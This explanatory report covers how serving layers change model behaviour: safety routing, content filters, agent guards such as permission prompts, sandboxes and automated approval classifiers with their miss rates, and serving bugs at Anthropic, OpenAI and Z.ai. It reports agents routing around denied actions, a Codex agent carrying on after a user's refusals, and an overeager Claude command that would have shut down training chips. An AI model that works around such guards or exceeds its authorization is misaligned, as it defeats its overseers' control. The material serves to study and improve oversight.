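In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a system that could change the model in ChatGPT during a conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained that when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system could switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed to take extra care (quoted in Willison, 2025). It decided separately for each message, and the switch was temporary. ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

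Many users objected, especially those who had chosen GPT-4o for its warmth. The Decoder describes a technical review by a user called Lex, who found that harmless personal messages often went to a stricter model named "gpt-5-chat-safety". Questions about the model's own personality or awareness also triggered the switch. Critics found this patronizing and complained that ChatGPT didn't tell users when it switched models. They also felt that OpenAI was confusing protecting children with restricting adults.

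OpenAI had first presented the idea as a safeguard for people in "acute distress". It wanted one because the flattering version of GPT-4o released that April had endorsed users' harmful feelings. A stronger reasoning model might detect a crisis that a faster one would miss, and a user in crisis is poorly placed to choose a model from a menu.

The users' own experiments show that harmless messages could trigger a switch, but not how often this happened in ordinary use. Frequent false alarms would not be surprising, because few emotional messages come from people in danger. For someone who valued GPT-4o's manner, a colder reply in the middle of a personal conversation was a real loss, though OpenAI could reasonably consider a false alarm minor because the user still got an answer. A label would at least have explained the colder reply. OpenAI kept its safety switches when it ended other automatic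 switching for Plus and Pro subscribers in September 2026.

### Filters that developers can adjust

Some vendors let developers set the blocking threshold. In 2025, Google's documentation for the Gemini API listed four adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. For each, developers could block content starting at a low, medium or high probability of being unsafe, or turn the filter off. Google kept other protections, such as those for child safety, permanently on.

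Microsoft's filters for OpenAI models on Azure rated hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm by severity, and by default blocked anything rated medium or high. Customers could make the filters stricter but needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off completely.

Filters based on probability and filters based on severity can produce opposite results. A mild insult is almost certainly harassment but not very severe, so a probability filter may block it when a severity filter would let it through. An ambiguous sentence that might describe extreme violence could have the reverse outcome. A developer who moves an application from one service to the other therefore can't simply copy the settings. A game whose characters threaten each other may work on one service but have its dialogue repeatedly blocked on the other.

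### DeepSeek's app and its open weights

The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a clear example of replacement. It publishes its model weights, so outsiders can compare the filtered app with the model alone. In January 2025, WIRED magazine tested the DeepSeek-R1 model in DeepSeek's app, on another company's servers and on its own computer.

In the app, WIRED asked how the authorities treat Chinese journalists who report on sensitive topics. The model began a long answer that mentioned censorship and detention. Shortly before it finished, the text vanished and a message appeared suggesting a chat about mathematics, coding or logic instead. The model could evidently write the answer, so the deletion came from a check on its output.

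The copies running outside the app did not delete their answers in this way. They still avoided some political subjects or repeated the Chinese government's position on them, which suggests that this behavior came from training. A user of the app could therefore encounter both kinds of censorship in one conversation, but only the deletions came from the serving stack.

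## How do guards on tool calls change what an agent does?

An agent is a language model that works through a task by making a series of tool calls, such as editing a file or running a program. Guards are the rules and systems that control whether each call goes ahead. Different guards can lead an agent with the same weights and the same request to finish the job, stop to ask a question or report that it failed.

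### The agent loop

An agent repeats four steps:

1. The model writes a tool call, such as a shell command.
2. The harness, the product software around the model, checks that the call has a valid form. A faulty host can lose usable calls at this point.
3. A guard allows the call, changes it, holds it for approval or denies it.
4. The harness runs an allowed call and adds the output to the text the model reads. After a denial, it adds an error message or a reason instead.

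The model then writes its next call based on that text. These guards check the actions a model is about to take, whereas safety classifiers for chat check what it reads and writes.

### The main kinds of guard

A permission prompt shows the user a proposed action and waits for an answer. In its Manual mode, Claude Code shows one before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or use the network, according to Anthropic. Users can list commands that the agent may always run, which reduces the number of prompts, and can ban others. A narrow rule might allow only "npm test", which runs a project's tests. A rule that allows every command starting with "python" permits almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or send data.

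A sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses a command, and any program it starts, can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex combines a sandbox with an approval policy, which determines when Codex must ask to go beyond the sandbox. On a user's own computer, the default sandbox lets Codex edit files in the project folder but blocks network access. Sandboxing reduces the number of approval prompts because actions inside the sandbox don't need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports an 84 percent reduction in the company's internal use.

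Automated approval replaces the user's review with a second model's. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and Anthropic began making it the default in August 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that reading files and editing the project need no review. For most other actions, a classifier examines the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. OpenAI's equivalent, Auto-review, also gives its reviewer the agent's visible updates and tool outputs.

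The last kind of guard checks tool results for prompt injection, which is when an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file. In auto mode, a separate program scans the results and adds a warning to suspicious ones before the model reads them.

### One request under three configurations

Suppose a user asks Codex to install httpx, a Python package that the project needs, and run the tests. The weights, prompt and reasoning effort are the same each time:

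| | Network on | Network off, approval on request | Network off, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install command | Runs | Waits for the user | Fails |
| What the model reads next | Confirmation that the package is installed | The same, if the user approves | An error message |
| Likely next step | Runs the tests | Runs the tests | Tries another route or gives up |
| What the user sees | Test results | A question, then test results | A report of failure, or results from a workaround |

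A user who starts the second configuration and leaves may return to find an unanswered question and no test results. In the third, the agent might look for a copy of httpx already on the computer, or write a simple substitute. Without a network, Python's installer typically ends by reporting that it found no matching package, as it does when a package doesn't exist, so the agent may also misunderstand the problem.

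According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the cloud version of Codex originally had no network access while it worked. Users asked for a choice, partly because an agent may need a package that they forgot to install. They can now decide for each project which sites the agent may reach. For its own staff, OpenAI allows expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

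Claude Code's auto mode would probably allow the installation without a permission prompt, because its classifier by default allows packages that the project's files list as requirements.

### What a model does after a denial

A denial can affect later steps because it stays in the text the model reads. In the third configuration, the agent might keep avoiding the network even after the user has turned it on.

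The wording of a denial also affects what the agent does next. A block by the operating system often looks like any other error, so the agent may reasonably try another route. Anthropic's Claude Code prompts the model to analyse such failures, and the model may then ask to run the command outside the sandbox. When a reviewer denies an action in Codex, the model gets the reason and an instruction not to seek the same result through a workaround. It must find a safer alternative or stop and ask, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. If the review times out, Codex sends the model a message that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe.

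Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how restrictions affect whole tasks. They ran 12 agents on programming and system tasks, with and without a strict policy that allowed only listed sites, made most folders read-only and removed administrator rights. The agents met the limits only as ordinary errors. These are the results for the 82 tasks that remained solvable:

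| Outcome | No restrictions | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The agents rarely gave up. Their successful runs under the strict policy used 26 percent more tokens than successful runs of the same task without it. The researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex 100 times on each of two tasks, with and without the policy. The policy roughly tripled the typical cost on both tasks, almost entirely because the agent rebuilt blocked software from its source code or looked for substitute data. The success rate stayed at 84 percent on one task and fell from 90 to 29 percent on the other.

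A workaround can also alarm the user. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners, one of whom had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking but carried on, and the user could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. The paper recommends that tools distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, a user who says "don't read my passwords file" has not ruled out other ways of getting the password, as "do nothing that requires my password" would.

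### How carefully people approve

Permission prompts protect only the users who read them. In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed them, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default.

People may review permission prompts less carefully than they think. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on code while one permission prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of them rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own work at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automated system does better. But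 the fall during a session is good evidence that repeated prompts make people less attentive.

Ordinary users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that figure alone proves little because most commands are harmless. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, though some of those rejections are probably requests for changes.

Part of the problem may be that approval prompts tell the user too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in current products show only a raw command on a single line, which is less informative than a plan or a preview of the changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file.

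People seem to become less careful in the same way when they review an agent's finished code. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent. The approval rate for changes written by people fell in the same projects over that period. Some of the increase could reflect trust the agents had earned, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers checked less thoroughly.

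Better design could reduce the number of approval prompts. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to a specific effect. With these designs, agents completed all 97 harmless tasks with no wrongful blocks and an average of 0.75 prompts per task. The approvers were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether real people would read those prompts more carefully.

### How accurate automated approval is

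Automated approval removes nearly all the interruptions that manual approval would cause. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox handled 9,280, and Auto-review checked the other 720, approving 713 and denying seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

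In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls. A quick first check flagged 8.5 percent, and a second one cleared most of those. After a false alarm, the agent usually finds another way with a single retry. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Missed actions are the more serious error. "Overeager" here means that the agent went beyond what the user had authorized:

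| Reviewer | Dangerous actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code classifier, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code classifier, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial prompt injections | 0.7% |
| Claude Code classifier, August 2026 | Commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers | 11% |
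| Human testers, August 2026 | The same commands | 86.4% |

The tests differ too much to rank the two companies' systems. The 17 percent represents only about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated weak evidence of permission as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not authorize the agent to overwrite the project's shared history.

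Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The company still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

### How well guards stop planted instructions

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios with planted instructions, ten times each. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03 percent of the attacks succeeded with full access and 5.83 percent with Auto-review. The weights were the same, so the guards probably stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

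None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09 percent even with permission checks turned off, so most of the protection must have come from the models' training or other parts of the product. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could perform differently.

### Damage prevented and work lost

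The main argument for guards is that they can still work when the model makes a mistake. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down hundreds of chips being used for training. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

Fixed rules and sandboxes are the most dependable guards because they don't rely on a model's judgement. If a user tells Claude "don't push" (upload code), the classifier will block attempts to push. But the classifier finds that instruction by rereading the conversation, and the harness may drop the message when it shortens a long session. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule for anything that must never happen. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

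Frequent permission prompts can leave users with less protection than a looser system would. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports about agents and files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them, and the researchers explain that some users turn it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off.

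Guards can also make a capable agent look incompetent. In the tests by Davidovich and colleagues, the strict policy made seven of the original 89 tasks impossible. On another task, the agents had to install a database tool but could not write to the usual folder. Many built it in a permitted folder that the automatic grader did not check, so every attempt was marked as a failure. When the researchers changed the grader to accept that location, the success rate rose from 0 to 80.6 percent.

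## How have serving faults made unchanged models worse?

A fault in the serving stack can make a model lose its earlier reasons for editing a file or put Thai characters into an English answer, even when its weights haven't changed. Anthropic has published the most detailed accounts of such faults. *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs that affected Claude in August and September 2025. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three changes to Claude Code and related products in March and April 2026, none of which affected the API.

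| Problem | Dates | Layer | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short requests sent to long-context servers | 5 August to mid-September 2025 | Load balancing | Sonnet 4 |
| Stray characters | 25 August to 2 September 2025 | Inference engine | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Missing top token | Late August to 12 September 2025 | Compiler and sampling code | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 |
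| Lower default effort | 4 March to 7 April 2026 | Harness | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Erased reasoning | 26 March to 10 April 2026 | Harness | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limits | 16 to 20 April 2026 | System prompt | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

### Short requests on the wrong servers

By August 2025, Anthropic had configured some servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 with a context window of a million tokens. From 5 August, a routing error sent some ordinary short requests to those servers, where they got worse answers. Anthropic didn't explain in its report why the long-context configuration had this effect.

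The error affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to the load balancer sent many more short requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30 percent of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The error was much rarer on other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18 percent of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004 percent on Google's Vertex AI.

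Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server as the earlier ones. Suppose 1,000 people each send 50 messages, and 400 of the 50,000 messages (0.8 percent) go to the wrong server. If the load balancer chose a server independently for each message, about 330 people would get at least one bad answer, and most of them would get only one. With completely sticky routing, eight people would get all 400 bad answers. Anthropic's system was somewhere between these extremes, so a few users got bad answers much more often than the average user did.

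Users had complained of poor answers since early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish these reports from the usual mix of feedback. By the end of the month, the complaints were frequent and persistent enough that Anthropic opened an investigation, which uncovered all three bugs. It began to deploy corrected routing on 4 September.

### Thai characters in English answers

On 25 August Anthropic misconfigured its API servers that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A feature meant to speed up the engine then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and a programmer might get code with an obvious syntax error. Top-p sampling doesn't protect against this kind of fault, because it removes only tokens with low probabilities.

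The bug affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters. A status notice covering the same days, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), attributed malformed responses and trouble with tool calls on Opus 4.1 to a new version of the inference stack. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, Willison (2025) wrote that the incident lasted 56.5 hours and thought it notable because complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded.

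### How the likeliest token disappeared

The other bug of that summer could remove the most probable token from the list of candidates. It involved XLA, the compiler that turns Anthropic's code into instructions for TPUs, and it developed in stages:

1. Claude's next-token probabilities were 16-bit numbers, but part of the TPU works naturally with 32-bit ones. To save time, XLA converted some operations to 32 bits and left others at 16.
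2. Two operations could therefore disagree about which token was on top. Suppose "clear" has a probability of 0.4010 and "blue" has 0.4005. In 32-bit arithmetic "clear" is ahead, but in BF16 both round to 0.4004, so an operation at that precision may pick "blue".
3. This kind of disagreement sometimes made the top token drop out altogether. Anthropic noticed the problem at temperature zero in December 2024 and added a workaround.
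4. In late August 2025, Anthropic's engineers rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem properly. They then removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
5. The workaround had also been hiding a fault in approximate top-k, a fast method of finding the most likely tokens. The method is supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely ones. With certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results and could lose the most likely token.

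The damage depends on how many good tokens remain. In the earlier sky example, losing "clear" would usually produce "blue", and the sentence would still make sense. But if the model had given the correct digit in a calculation a 99 percent probability, losing that token would guarantee an error.

The batch size depends on other people's traffic, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault also changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on, so turning on those tools to investigate could make it disappear.

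Anthropic first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. User complaints about Opus 3 then seemed to fit the same cause, so Anthropic reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution. It also switched to exact top-k, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency. Exact top-k can include slightly different tokens near the top-p cutoff, so Anthropic warned that a few developers might want to readjust top-p.

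### Lower effort in Claude Code

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default reasoning effort to high. For some users, the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Anthropic therefore made medium the default on 4 March and explained why in a message inside the product.

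Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April, Anthropic reversed the decision, which it now calls the wrong trade-off. Anthropic knew what it had changed, so there was no hidden bug to find. It learned from the complaints that users would rather wait longer for better answers.

### The bug that erased earlier reasoning

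Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation so the model can see on later turns why it made each edit. But if a session is idle for long enough, the server's cached results for the conversation expire, and the next message is slow and expensive. In an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, cited in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, a user with 900,000 tokens of context who paused for an hour could spend a significant part of their usage allowance on the next message.

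On 26 March Anthropic released a change to Claude Code meant to shorten sessions that had been idle for more than an hour by deleting their old reasoning once, when the user returned. Because of a bug, Claude Code kept deleting reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

Suppose a programmer returns from lunch and asks Claude to repair a payment system. On the first turn, Claude reasons that it must not change an old database table because another program still uses it. Over the next few turns, it edits several files. The intended design would have removed Claude's reasoning from before lunch and kept all its reasoning from after. The bug kept only the latest block, so by the third or fourth turn Claude could see its edits but not why it had avoided the table, and it might then change the table. If the programmer sent a message while Claude was in the middle of using a tool, even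 the reasoning from the current turn was lost.

Users said Claude was forgetful and repetitive and chose odd tools. Many also complained that they reached their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the same bug caused this, because each deletion changed the text, so the server could no longer reuse its cached results for what followed.

Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them changed how reasoning was displayed, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic released a fix on 10 April.

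### A limit of 25 words

Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. When Anthropic launched the model on 16 April, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words. The same line limited final responses to 100 words unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. It said the line, combined with other prompt changes, had harmed coding.

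A limit on visible text can affect the quality of a model's work because it reads its own earlier remarks on later turns. A note such as "the test fails because the date is stored as text" may help the model several steps later. Anthropic had already observed that writing more made Opus 4.7 better at hard problems.

InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that the instructions remained in the prompt after Anthropic had withdrawn them. But the phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", differ from the line Anthropic removed. The user may have found other requests for brevity that Anthropic had never promised to delete.

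### How large was the decline?

The 3 percent figure applies only to the word limits. Anthropic published no measurement for the caching bug, which probably did more harm to the sessions it affected. The company described the loss from medium effort only as slight.

Outside estimates are much higher but harder to interpret. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Dave Kennedy, head of the security firm TrustedSec, said his team had measured a 47 percent drop in code quality. That measure combined defects, security problems and completed tasks, so it isn't comparable with a score on one evaluation. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52 percent of coding tasks. The much older Opus 4.1 did so in 51 percent, so this looks like a persistent weakness and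 is weak evidence of a decline in March.

Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions and, according to InfoQ, found that Claude had become quicker to edit files, less likely to research the problem first, and shallower in its reasoning. Either lower effort or missing reasoning could have this effect.

### Why internal tests missed the problems

A fault that affects few requests is hard to detect from an average score. Suppose Sonnet 4 answered 80 percent of test questions correctly on a normal server and 60 percent on a wrong one. If 0.8 percent of requests went to the wrong server, its average score would fall by 0.16 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a point. Even when misrouting peaked at 16 percent of requests, the drop would have been only 3.2 points, and a tester would have had to run the test during that hour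 to see it.

In 2025 Anthropic didn't continuously run its quality tests on the systems that served customers, though it has since promised to. A test on a correctly configured server can't reveal that the load balancer is sending customers to a different one. Anthropic says its evaluations also missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. For instance, a stray character in a line of code may cause an error that the model then corrects, so the final result still passes.

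Privacy rules also slowed the investigation. Anthropic restricts its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the answers people complained about.

By 2026 faults were harder to detect because many Anthropic employees were using different software from customers, working with builds of Claude Code that contained features under test. The caching bug also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, which automated tests are unlikely to include. The faulty code passed human and automated reviews as well as several kinds of test. Opus 4.7 found the bug when Anthropic later gave it the same code to review, along with the other code it depended on, but Opus 4.6 did not.

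### Why the decline looked random

Faults that overlap can produce contradictory reports. These are the periods in spring 2026 when each change was active:

| Period | Active in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| 4 to 25 March | Lower effort |
| 26 March to 6 April | Lower effort and erased reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | Erased reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | None of the three |
| 16 to 19 April | Word limits |

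A user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed no change before 16 April. Someone who kept the default effort and took long breaks would have seen Claude get worse twice, improve twice and then get worse again. A developer calling the API from a separate program would have seen no change. If these three had compared experiences online, they would probably have concluded that the decline was imaginary or that Anthropic was treating customers differently.

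The pattern in 2025 was just as confusing. Opus 4.1 recovered on 28 August, but the next day the load-balancing change made Sonnet 4's problems much worse. Some users saw foreign characters, while others got plausible but weaker answers. When complaints surged on 29 August, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with the load balancer, because the change had seemed routine.

### Similar faults at OpenAI and Z.ai

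On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to write nonsense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes this to an optimization that made inference kernels produce incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. The model then produced slightly wrong numbers for its tokens, so the words made no sense together.

OpenAI's investigation of its programming tool Codex in October 2025 had a less definite outcome. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a report written with the Codex team, found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. The team did find several smaller problems:

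- Some older hardware performed slightly worse in tests, and OpenAI stopped using it.
- Results got worse each time Codex summarized a long conversation to save space, and a growing share of sessions included such summaries.
- A bug in constrained sampling, a form of masking, made the model switch languages in the middle of an answer. In one example it moved from English to Korean. OpenAI believes this affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

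Changes in how people used Codex may therefore explain part of the apparent decline. Users had also connected more tools to Codex over time, and OpenAI recommends keeping such set-ups simple.

The investigation was thorough, but it missed at least one fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the outside developer Fitch describes a bug that OpenAI released on 1 October 2025, a month before the report. Programs started by Codex could receive different environment variables (settings that tell a program where to find things) from the user's own command line, and could then run slowly without any error message. The bug appeared only in public release builds and only on some computers. Fitch reported the cause in January 2026, and OpenAI fixed it.

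The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, found faults that appeared under heavy traffic. Users of its GLM-5 model had reported garbled and repetitive text in long programming tasks. According to *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, engineers could not reproduce the problem until they imitated the load on the live service. Z.ai uses separate machines for prefill and decode. Under load, the engine sometimes gave a piece of cache memory to a new request while data from an old one was still arriving. It could also read cached data that had not finished loading. To solve these problems, Z.ai made the machines wait for confirmation before reusing or reading the memory.

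Z.ai's engineers also used speculative decoding to watch for faults. If the large model suddenly rejects nearly all the small model's drafts, the cache may be corrupt. If it accepts almost all of them, the text may be stuck in a loop. The engine can stop the answer in either case.

*Smaller, faster, safer* describes how the hosting company Cloudflare guards against the same kind of mix-up. Its system labels each piece of cache memory and changes the label whenever another request takes that piece over. If the label doesn't match, the engine abandons the request. In Cloudflare's tests, the system reduced tokens processed per second by less than 1 percent.

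Complaints continued later in 2026, though they are weaker evidence than these investigations. The AI Downside's *‘Gotten Lazy’* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, collects late-August remarks from Reddit about shorter answers from Perplexity and Claude and tighter limits on Codex. Such remarks don't establish whether a fault, a deliberate change or chance was responsible. A week later, The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) collected complaints about Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Those were new models, so a difference in quality could have come from their weights.

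### Do vendors degrade models to save money?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was secretly making Claude worse because it lacked computing power. The company denied this in 2025, writing that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load". Its *Model output quality* (2025) contains a similar denial from earlier in the investigation. In 2026 the company denied it again, saying that it would "never intentionally degrade our models".

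The suspicion was reasonable. Anthropic told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and it had tightened usage limits at those times. Five of the six problems also involved something meant to make Claude faster or cheaper to run, including the approximate top-k method and the word limits. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought that Anthropic had really wanted to cut the cost of idle sessions and that "latency" was an excuse. Anthropic's account gives this view some support, because it first says the caching change was meant to reduce delay but later also mentions the cost to users of resuming a session.

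However, the details of the faults fit accident better than a secret plan. Thai characters and missing tokens save no money. The caching bug made the server repeat work needlessly, so it probably increased Anthropic's costs. The worst hour for misrouted requests was on a Sunday, and the surge followed a change to the load balancer. All three of the 2026 changes were in the software around Claude Code, which explains why they spared the API more simply than a secret plan does. Critics could still point out that API customers pay for each token, while many people buy Claude Code for a fixed monthly fee.

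Anthropic's denial is still narrower than it may sound to a customer. The company knew that medium effort was slightly less capable but chose it because it thought users would prefer the speed. It knowingly lowered the quality of the default product without altering the model. OpenAI made a similar choice in January 2026 when it shortened GPT-5.2's thinking time. Trading some quality for speed can be sensible, and Anthropic did announce its change, although many users evidently missed the announcement or didn't act on it.

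Vendors also make efficiency changes that they expect to be harmless. In the August 2025 notice copied by IsDown, Anthropic said that it often makes such changes and always intends to keep the quality of responses the same. Cloudflare, which is unusually open about its changes, stores GLM-5.2's weights at 4 bits and Kimi K2.6's cache at 8 bits, and says the smaller cache reduces the cost per token by roughly 30 percent. It describes the effect on quality as indistinguishable, and most of its test scores moved by less than a point in either direction. One Kimi score fell from 80.29 to 79.29 percent, which could be chance. But Dutta and colleagues showed that nearly equal averages can hide many changed answers, so a customer may notice a difference that doesn't show up in the vendor's tests.

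## How can an outsider tell which layer changed?

An outsider can often narrow down the cause by repeating one request and changing one part of the set-up at a time. With a closed model, this rarely proves which layer is responsible, because only the vendor can see its servers. It helps to check first that something has changed.

### Why impressions mislead

A forum can fill up with sincere complaints about a model even when the model and its serving stack haven't changed. Suppose a model completes 70 percent of a programmer's tasks on average, and the programmer gives it ten tasks a week. In about 15 percent of weeks, it will complete five or fewer by chance. Among 10,000 such programmers, about 1,500 would get results that bad in any given week, and they are more likely to post about it than the people who had a good week.

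The tasks may also change. Suppose the model completes 90 percent of easy tasks and 40 percent of hard ones. If 40 percent of the tasks are hard, it completes 70 percent overall. If people come to trust the model and the share of hard tasks rises to 46 percent, the overall rate falls to 67 percent, although the model is as good as before.

Complaints still deserve attention, since users noticed faults at Anthropic that the company's own tests had missed.

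### How many tasks a fair test needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of independent tasks needed in each period:

n = 16p(1 − p) / d²

To detect a drop of d from a success rate of p, a tester needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² tasks before the suspected change and the same number after it. For a fall from 70 to 67 percent, that is 16 × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.03², or about 3,700 tasks per period. The test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop of that size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. A fall from 70 to 50 percent would take only 84 tasks per period.

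The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded. The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms, the 0.84 sets the chance of detection, and the 2 accounts for sampling error in both periods.

Using the same tasks in both periods reduces the number. Only tasks whose result changes then tell the tester anything, and the formula becomes roughly

n = 8q / d²

where q is the share of tasks with a different result the second time. For two unrelated sets of tasks, q would be 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 percent, which gives 3,700 again. If the tasks are the same and only 10 percent of results change, about 890 are enough. In that case 6.5 percent of the tasks go from right to wrong and 3.5 percent go from wrong to right.

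Random sampling also flips some results, so running each task several times and averaging helps further. But pairing requires tasks and results saved before the suspected change, which most people who complain don't have.

### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

Readers can attribute even a large, well-measured difference to the wrong cause. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. In the first version of their paper, the model's accuracy at recognizing prime numbers fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52 to 10 percent. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had got worse.

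Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. When they tried numbers that were not prime, the March version still nearly always answered "prime", while the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version seemed able to do the task, and only the habitual answer had changed. The programming test had a similar problem. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted that as a failure without checking whether the code was correct.

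The critics were right that the results did not show a loss of capability, but GPT-4's behaviour had changed, and software that directly ran the code it generated would have broken. A test that included both prime and composite numbers, and removed the formatting marks before running the code, could have distinguished a change in behaviour from a loss of capability. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the two versions were openly different, so the comparison also provides little evidence about hidden changes.

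### Changing one layer at a time

Someone with a prompt that seems to have stopped working can go through these steps:

| Step | What to do | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the request | Send it ten times in new chats | Random draws, or servers that behave differently |
| Fix the settings | Choose the model and effort by hand, and turn off memory, custom instructions and search | A changed default or added context |
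| Compare app with API | Send the same text to the same named model at the same effort | The app's prompt, router, filters or model version |
| Compare hosts | Try another company that serves the model | One host's software, precision or limits |
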